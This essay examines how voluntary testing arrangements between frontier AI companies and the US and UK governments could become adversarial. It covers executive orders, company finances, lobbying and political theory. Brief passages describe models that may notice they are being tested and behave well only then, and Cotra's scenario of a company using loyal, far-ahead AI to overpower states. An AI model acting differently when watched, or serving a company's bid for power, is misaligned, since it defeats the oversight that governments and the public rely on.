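# How relations between leading AI companies and governments may turn adversarial as the companies grow

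## What governments get from AI companies, and on what terms

In the United States and Britain, relations between governments and the leading AI companies rest mostly on agreement and only a little on law. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Governments want to learn what these models can do, especially in hacking and weapons-making, before criminals and hostile states can use them. They learn much of this because the companies choose to give them access. The companies deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, in the United States and with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Both offices test frontier models, but neither has the legal power to demand access to one.

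This arrangement took shape when the companies were much smaller. As they grow richer, more useful to the state and more able to resist it, the relationship may turn adversarial. Each side may expect the other to use information or dependence against it, and so withhold cooperation, litigate or coerce. Some observers expect this, while others think the two sides will keep cooperating because they need each other, or worry that they are already too close. How much governments would lose in a breakdown depends on what they receive now and how secure their access to it is.

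### What a company can share

The most familiar thing governments get from AI companies is pre-release access, which lets government testers use a model before customers can. Its main value is that it gives governments more time to prepare. Ball and Frazier (2026) point out in *Kicking the Tires* that companies understand a new model weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against its misuse can start to prepare. They give the example of Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release in the spring of 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI tested Mythos and found that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. Without pre-release access, officials would have had to wait for a public launch to learn this, and attackers could have learned it the same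 day.

A company can also supply a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A tester who asks the public product for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model knows. A thief, or a user who got round the filters, would have access to that knowledge. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that evaluators use these versions to look for routes to making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour that people might struggle to control at scale. Testing both versions shows how much of a product's safety depends on its safeguards, but the version with reduced safeguards is also the one a company has most reason to fear losing.

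Model internals and reasoning records provide evidence about why a model did something, which its answers alone may not reveal. Internals are the numbers that make up the model (its weights) and the activity inside it as it computes. Reasoning records are the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. A model that behaves well in a test may be well-behaved, or it may have noticed that it was being tested, and the reasoning record sometimes shows which.

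For the remaining items, governments receive reports more than access. A company's own test results cover months of development and include models it never releases, which is more than a government team could repeat in a few weeks. Incident reports describe failures that outsiders might otherwise not hear of until they were harmed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times account that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before an autonomous AI breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government with a mandatory channel for such warnings could have asked about them earlier. Sharing usage data, meaning records of what customers do with a model, intrudes on privacy the most, but it can reveal attempted crime or foreign espionage that no laboratory test would.

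Officials with access to a company's systems can measure for themselves, but for results, incident reports and usage data they depend on what the company chooses to look for and pass on. A company can therefore share less without formally ending any arrangement.

### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Still under that name, it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum created a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to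 suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

Neither memorandum included a penalty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with SB-1047, a California bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which would have punished violations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the federal agreement and said such things should happen at the national level, which TechRepublic took as a dig at the bill. So from the start, at least one company could weigh voluntary access against a binding alternative that it liked less.

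Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the office as CAISI in June 2025, and its purpose moved from safety research towards national security. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements' stated aims now included understanding the state of international AI competition. CAISI could evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and evaluators from across government could take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

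CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. That is a substantial number for such a new office, but it is hard to interpret because it seems to include assessments made after release as well as before, and NIST did not break it down by company or report what any developer changed as a result. NIST did not list internals, reasoning records or usage data in either announcement among the things companies had agreed to provide, though "information-sharing", one of the purposes of the 2026 agreements, could be read to cover some of them.

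The Next Web reports that CAISI's agreements with AI companies are not contracts and that a company can leave at any time. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, no subpoena power and no authority to delay a release. Its access is voluntary, meaning that a company grants it by agreement and can withdraw it without breaking a law. So far, only draft bills would give CAISI statutory access, which companies would be legally required to provide.

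This kind of arrangement also depends on the people who run it, and CAISI has not kept its directors long. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). By late October the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). Most of the events of 2026 happened while it was still called CAISI.

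Under the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the office leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against foreign rules that it considers burdensome, so it both tests the companies and, to that extent, advocates for them.

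### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second channel for early access, closer to the intelligence agencies. Most of the order, which the White House published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defending government networks, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. It set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had only a consulting role.

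Under section 3, the departments were to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. They were also to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Through it, a company can ask whether a model still in development is over the threshold, and can give the government access to a covered model. The company can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

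Only cyber capability counts towards the designation. A model with alarming knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify, though it would still fall within the scope of CAISI's own testing. Because the benchmark is classified, a company may not be able to tell how its model measures against it without first approaching the government. The order leaves officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

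Under the signed order, government access to a model runs for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The EDUCAUSE article also notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that industry objected. If a company planned to release a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, government access could begin on 2 August under the signed text, rather than in early October, a month after the banks received the model.

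The wording is also weaker because thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply. It sets no rule for a company that skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The president probably could not have imposed one anyway. Ball and Frazier, writing a month before the order, reviewed the most likely statutes and found none that fitted. The best candidate, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets a president direct companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and lets the Commerce Department gather information on the state of the industrial base. Neither power is a good fit for forcing a company to disclose an AI model. An analysis in Just Security similarly concludes that a permit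 system without a statute behind it would quickly fail in court.

The no-licensing clause protects companies less than it seems to, however. It limits how officials may read section 3 but not their other powers. Under a separate provision, the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue to enforce the clause. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) judged that this had in effect created a licensing regime that might extend to other companies.

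### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the administration over the records. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions*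 which models the framework covers, or whether a company that joins may share its models with foreign governments.

Some of the practice is public. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, though it had planned an open launch. Altman wrote publicly that the government had requested this. OpenAI released the model more widely after Axios reported, on 8 July, that the administration had given the green light. The administration later reviewed Astra, a more capable OpenAI model, before its release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman called that review productive and noted that it was voluntary, but said OpenAI "of course did it."

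*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress paper that Conner also wrote, argues that these events show the programme is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just watched the government act against Anthropic. The order of events fits that reading but does not prove it, because OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with a model of this kind and to want good relations with Washington. OpenAI could legally have refused, though no one outside knows what the consequences would have been.

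At the end of September the White House added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump described the pact as "morally binding". According to Duball's outline of the terms, the information goes to auditors and company boards, so a government that wanted to read the audits would again need the companies' consent.

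### Britain's access

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, but from a weaker position. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It arranges access with each company, tests the model for a limited period and gives the company its findings, and the company decides what to do about them. NIST lists some pre-deployment tests that the British and American institutes carried out together. UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos shows that the access can be deep, and Altman names it alongside the American institute when he calls for closer engagement. But most of the companies that matter to it are American, and if the unpublished US framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, even a willing company might have to refuse Britain access. Other governments have accepted less. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October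 2025. Its announcement, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods but does not mention access to models.

### From bargaining to coercion

A company and a government can have friction without being adversaries. The steps below are a rough way to sort events, not an established measure.

| Step | The company | The government |
|---|---|---|
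| Cooperation | Shares early and answers follow-up questions | Keeps to the agreed purpose and returns its findings |
| Hard bargaining | Contests timing, scope and secrecy, but wants a deal | Presses for more, but accepts a compromise |
| Minimal compliance | Gives what the wording demands and no more | Gives little feedback and guards its own findings |
| Litigation | Sues, or answers only through lawyers | Sues, subpoenas or opens investigations |
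| Refusal or coercion | Withdraws access or declines to supply | Uses bans, orders or penalties to force a change |

The dispute over the length of the order's review window was hard bargaining between two sides that expected to keep working together, and they settled on a number. The relationship becomes adversarial when one side holds back because it fears what the other will do with what it gets. That can happen at minimal compliance, the step outsiders are least likely to notice, because the agreement stays in force and the number of evaluations may keep rising. Motive is also hard to judge from outside, since a company that sends a model late because its engineers are busy looks much like one that sends it late on purpose.

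Litigation and coercion leave a public record. Anthropic and the Department of Defense have fought in federal court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the company from certain government procurement. The June export controls belong in the last row of the table because they forced models off the market.

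The steps need not happen in order, and a government may be at several of them at once. In the spring of 2026, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, had blacklisted the company.

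## The case that growth will set companies and governments against each other

Growth alone could push a company and a government from bargaining into coercion. A company with little revenue and few allies in Washington has reason to accept a test or a delay that it would fight if it were ten times larger. Officials who were content to rely on the company when it was small may decide they must control it once it is large. This could happen even if both sides act in good faith and their goals stay the same. The argument has several parts, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

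### What a delay costs

Anthropic is the easiest example because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the company's revenue for July to September as $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Suppose that a new model would bring in 25% of that revenue (a share made up for this example), that revenue arrives evenly over the 92 days, and that a delay loses every sale the model would have made in that time. The company would then take in about $185 million a day, including about $46 million from the model, and a 30-day delay would lose the company about $1.4 billion in revenue.

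The table repeats the calculation for the previous year's revenue and for two other review lengths that people debated while the White House drafted its order on frontier models.

| Length of delay | Cost at 2025 revenue | Cost at 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $53 million | $647 million |
| 30 days | $114 million | $1.39 billion |
| 90 days | $342 million | $4.16 billion |

The weakest assumption is that every sale would be lost. Customers waiting for a new model mostly keep paying for the old one, and if they kept up 80 percent of their spending, the 30-day delay would cost about $277 million. Government testing can also overlap with a company's own, in which case it adds no delay. On the other hand, a rival might release a better model during the wait, and some of the customers who switched would not come back. The company would also still have to cover its expenses. Nolan puts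 Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion, and much of the recent increase went on computing capacity that the company had already committed to buy.

The delay costs about 8 percent of a quarter's sales at either size, but the larger company has more reason to fight it, because lawyers, lobbyists and advertisements do not become twelve times more expensive when a company's revenue grows twelvefold. A $50 million campaign to prevent a 30-day delay would have used up 44 percent of the money it saved at the 2025 revenue, but less than 4 percent at the 2026 revenue. This reasoning applies to rules that hold back sales. Rules that mainly require staff and paperwork, such as a duty to report incidents, become less of a burden as a company grows, and a large company may even welcome them if they are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

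The export controls of June 2026 halted sales of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that it could face similar action again. Its revenue still grew by about 144 percent in the quarter when the halt began, although nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have grown without the halt.

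### Investors and fixed bills

Managers of a private company can give up revenue to please a government if a few owners agree. Anthropic's managers now answer to many more investors. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, the parent of xAI, had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. Anthropic's shares began trading at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Investors who pay that price for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue expect it to grow a great deal, and a long government review puts some of that growth at risk.

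The company's spending commitments also limit its managers. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so delaying a product by a month would not bankrupt it. But the plan works only if revenue keeps rising quickly. If a manager agrees to hold back a product, the company still has to pay for the data centres it expected that product to fill.

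SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how investors might pressure Anthropic. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it believed it had made the right decision.

Anthropic's structure protects it from some of this. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote the managers out, but they can sell their shares. If that lowered the share price,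 Anthropic would find it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

Competition may constrain the managers more than shareholders do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic would slow its development only as part of a change across the industry. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to speed up its AI development. A company in that position has good reason to refuse a concession that applies only to itself, but much less reason to refuse a rule that delays its competitors equally. The pressure of growth therefore does not have to turn a company against regulation in general.

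Investors may also want companies to avoid conflict with the government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, and Business Standard reports the company's fear that government measures could damage its reputation whatever the outcome. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. A shareholder who reads these warnings could reasonably ask the managers to settle. Financial pressure gives managers stronger reasons both to resist the government and to settle with it, and which reasons grow faster will depend on what the government is asking for.

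### Lobbying and elections

Growth also gives companies more money to resist governments. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. That is little by the standards of large American companies, and much less than people in the industry later spent on elections.

Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, aimed to block state rules on AI and punish lawmakers who proposed them, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Stan describes OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as backers. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, is more precise about the OpenAI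 link, tracing much of the money to an executive at the company or to its investors rather than to the company itself.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives figures from Sledge's review of Federal Election Commission records. Leading the Future and a second network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's state legislature. Bores lost in June. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

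The two networks spent this money on opposite sides, though people sometimes add the figures together as if the industry had spent it all for one purpose. Public First supports AI regulation, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026. The fight over Bores was partly between people who had made their money from different AI companies.

The spending was less effective in the autumn. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash across its network. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races. The committees' largest general election bet, in South Carolina, failed, and most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores told Sledge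 that the spending had helped draw attention to AI as an issue.

Large companies can clearly afford this kind of campaign. The two networks' total spending in the primaries equals less than seven hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It is much less clear that the campaigns make governments more obedient. A legislator who has survived an expensive attack from an industry is unlikely to trust it afterwards and has a good reason to campaign against it, so the spending may cause the conflict that its donors hoped to win.

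### How a 90-day review became a 30-day review

The change to the president's executive order is the best-documented case of the industry getting softer terms on early access. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to see the president sign the 90-day version the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already in the air.

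Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), officials had believed that Sacks supported the order, but the night before the planned signing he voiced concern about what the voluntary review might become. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the fear that it would become a de facto licence, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Musk denied having killed the order. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and spoke of the lead over China.

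Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared it with the leaked draft for its clients and found that the revision cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The only other notable difference it found was that officials had to consult the commerce secretary as well as NIST, which the secretary oversees. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also calls the signed text nearly identical to the draft.

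The companies reportedly objected on practical grounds. They feared that a longer window could delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests (The Washington Times, 2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that the 90-day window had a real drawback, because a company that took part would ship later than one that did not. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had released six models in one recent three-month period. A 90-day review of each could have left testers reviewing all six at once.

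The episode shows that a few people close to the president could delay a policy and that the number in it moved toward the one the industry preferred. It is weaker evidence that size leads to hostility. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most to lose from a long review of their newest models, had both indicated support for the voluntary vetting. Semafor also reports that OpenAI supported the order, and attributes the opponents' success to allies inside the administration. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry but thought that Sacks had "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

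The companies still had reason to fear a voluntary review, however short. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who said the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting. A shorter review would only partly address that worry, because a hostile official could do as much harm in 30 days as in 90. Some of Trump's supporters also wanted more government control. Days before the cancelled signing, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement had asked Trump to make testing mandatory.

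### When a company looks like a rival

So far, the government has mostly been the side asking for things. The conflict becomes more serious if officials come to see a company as a rival to the state. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made a version of this argument in *The Technopolar Moment*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, before the current generation of AI models existed. He argued that the largest technology firms had become geopolitical actors in their own right. They set and enforce the rules of digital spaces where people work, talk and buy things, and governments often cannot see into those spaces, let alone run them. In one of his examples, several platforms cut off Trump, then still president, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, without an order from any court or legislature.

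Bremmer did not expect every firm to quarrel with its government. Some would want open world markets and try to stay out of politics, some would tie themselves to their home state and become national champions, and some had founders who expected technology to replace the state. An AI company that sells to the military and warns of Chinese competition most resembles a national champion, the type that should be least likely to become an adversary. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* that states still control territory, taxes and armed force, and still have authority over technology firms. That seems right for 2021, but it is less clear whether it would remain true if a company had a technology that armies could not defend against.

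In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI. Companies already use it to find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them, and in time police forces and armies might depend on it too. This dependence is tolerable while several companies have about equally good AI, since a government can use one company's system to check another's. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years.

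If AI begins to speed up AI research a great deal, a lead of a few months becomes a dangerously large gap in ability. If research became twelve times faster, for example, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth three years of progress at today's pace. Its system might become so much stronger than everyone else's that no rival product or human institution could check it. Cotra describes two ways in which the company could then threaten a state. It could sell the government AI trained to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, and the army and police would come to rely on it. Or it could keep the AI and use it to develop weapons that endangered even the US military.

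The argument depends on the speed of the change, as Cotra says more than once. If research speeds up slowly, rivals have time to catch up. The lead must also last through the period of fast progress, even though staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and competitors copy what works. The leader must have enough computing power to turn its better ideas into better models, and the government must stay passive throughout.

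One reader, writing as Linch, doubted the last of these. Linch thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control the details of what the models were trained to value and when companies could release them. Linch also found this worrying, because it would give the same power to different people. Another reader, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it would be better to stop before AI could match human researchers at AI research.

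Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but argues that a close race leaves each of them less time to make its models safe. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. An outside party would have to check compliance with both requirements. These proposals go much further than the voluntary arrangements of 2026, because a company would have to reveal how advanced its unreleased models were.

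Cotra's scenario could cause a breakdown in relations even if it never comes true, though Cotra was not predicting one. An official who thinks there is even a small chance of it happening has reason to demand early access to a company's internal models, and perhaps to take control of them before it is too late. A company that expects this has reason to hide how far ahead it is. Each side would then see the other's precautions as evidence that its own fears were justified.

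### Which side presses harder

Two older theories about business and the state suggest different answers to the question of who would start such a conflict. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, set out the first in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private managers decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ. A government can forbid them from doing many things but cannot order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Officials know that voters will blame them if jobs disappear, so they avoid policies that might drive businesses away, often before anyone has lobbied them. Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) compared the result to a prison in which punishment is automatic. The punishment happens without any company planning it, when managers each respond to a new rule by investing a little less. Political scientists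 call this the structural power of business.

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, studied American companies abroad and described almost the reverse in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company considering a mine can go elsewhere, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and few conditions. The company cannot move the mine once it has been dug. By then the risk that justified the generous terms has passed and local people have learned how the business works, so the government asks for more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile's copper industry is the standard example. American companies developed its large mines early in the twentieth century. The Chilean state later raised the companies' taxes, took majority shares in some of the mines, and nationalised the large mines in 1971.

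In Lindblom's account, the company has the upper hand, and conflict is most likely when it demands more than a government can politically give or threatens to take its investment elsewhere. In Vernon's, the state becomes the aggressor after the company has invested, when the company has the most to lose.

Data centres fit Vernon's theory well. Before construction, a company can compare sites in many places, and local governments compete for it with tax breaks and promises of electricity. Afterwards, the building cannot move and depends on the local grid, water supply and tax code. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments suggest how much of the industry's money will soon be in this position. Much of it is not there yet, because the infrastructure meant to replace Anthropic's expensive short-term computing is not fully in service. Vernon would therefore expect governments to be polite for now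 and to ask for more once the buildings are running. Some of the risk will fall on other companies, since Anthropic's commitments include leases as well as purchases. A tenant can sometimes leave, but it would have to keep paying the rent or buy its way out of the lease.

An AI company's staff and model weights are easier to move than its buildings and machines. A researcher can resign or emigrate, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send them abroad far faster than they could move a single machine. This should make a government more careful, since a state that seized an AI company might be left with the buildings, a model that would be out of date within months, and few of the people who knew how to make the next one. Studies after Vernon's found something similar in other industries. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin reported in 1987 that foreign manufacturers tended not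 to lose bargaining power to host governments as mining and oil companies had, especially where technology kept changing and the host country still needed what the company would bring next.

Mobility protects a company less against its own government than against a foreign one. Vernon was writing about companies abroad, which could retreat to their home country. The leading AI companies that Washington deals with are American, and it can restrict the export of weights, refuse visas to foreign researchers and prosecute anyone who breaks the rules. The June restrictions showed how quickly it could use its power over exports. Britain deals with most of the same companies as a foreign host that wants their investment and models, so Lindblom's theory probably describes its position better.

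The events of 2026 fit neither theory perfectly. Trump said he stopped the May order because it might endanger the American lead. That is very close to what Lindblom described, with a race against China added to the usual fear of losing jobs. But Lindblom thought officials would hold back without being asked, and at least one of the order's opponents had to call the president. The export restrictions look more like the pressure Vernon expected from the state, but they came earlier than his theory predicts and affected a different asset, since the Commerce Department acted against models while much of the construction was still to come.

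Vernon's theory also implies that a company that expects its government to become hostile would be wise to start limiting voluntary access now, while relations are still good. A host government's position improves as it learns how the business works, so foreign companies had a reason to keep their most valuable knowledge at home. Testing a model does not teach officials how to train one, but it does teach them what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and records of how it was built would teach them more.

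## Two opposing views: lasting cooperation, and a danger in too much closeness

Growth can also bring a company and a government closer, because the leading AI companies need things that only a state can provide, and states increasingly need what the companies make. Some people expect this mutual dependence to keep the two sides cooperating despite their quarrels. Others agree that they will stay close but think the closeness is dangerous, because companies may capture the officials who oversee them, or officials may gradually take control of the companies.

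### What each side needs from the other

Data centres use a lot of electricity, and companies need permits to build power plants or connect to the grid. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI signed a pledge at the White House to cover the electricity costs of their own data centres. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*, they promised to find their own power or expand existing plants, and to pay for grid upgrades. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, who hoped the pledge would make long-term energy partnerships possible. The pledge gave the president an answer for voters worried about their bills, as well as giving the companies political support for data centres that many communities did not want.

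Companies also want protection from foreign rivals and spies. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model, can be a cheap way to copy some of that model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI has warned against the practice and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. A company can close a suspicious account, but only a government can put trade penalties on a foreign firm or limit the chips it can buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports as ways to hold China back.

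In return, the state gets military and intelligence tools, as well as economic growth. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, June 2026) cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that investment in data centres has sped up the American economy and lifted share prices. Officials also depend on the companies for early warning of new dangers.

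On this view, a complete break would hurt both sides so much that they will settle most disputes before reaching that point and keep working together through the rest. The NSA's use of Mythos while the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic supports this view, since the two sides kept working together during a very public fight.

### The calls for limits

On 30 November 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies called for limits on AI within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that most businesses have always fought such limits.

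In the most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models and submit to testing and audits. They would also have to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. Embedded evaluators could learn far more than testers who get a finished model for a few weeks, and the government's access would no longer depend on a company's consent.

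OpenAI's proposal was broader and vaguer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind committed to the least. He endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's appeal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) for nations to agree that humans must always control AI.

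A company that wants to slow down might ask for a law partly because it would slow competitors too. Only a government can pass such a law, so companies that want to slow down have another reason to depend on the state.

Sceptics think the companies should start by restraining themselves. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, asked in September why AI companies needed government permission to slow down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) interprets OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of proposing no limits at all.

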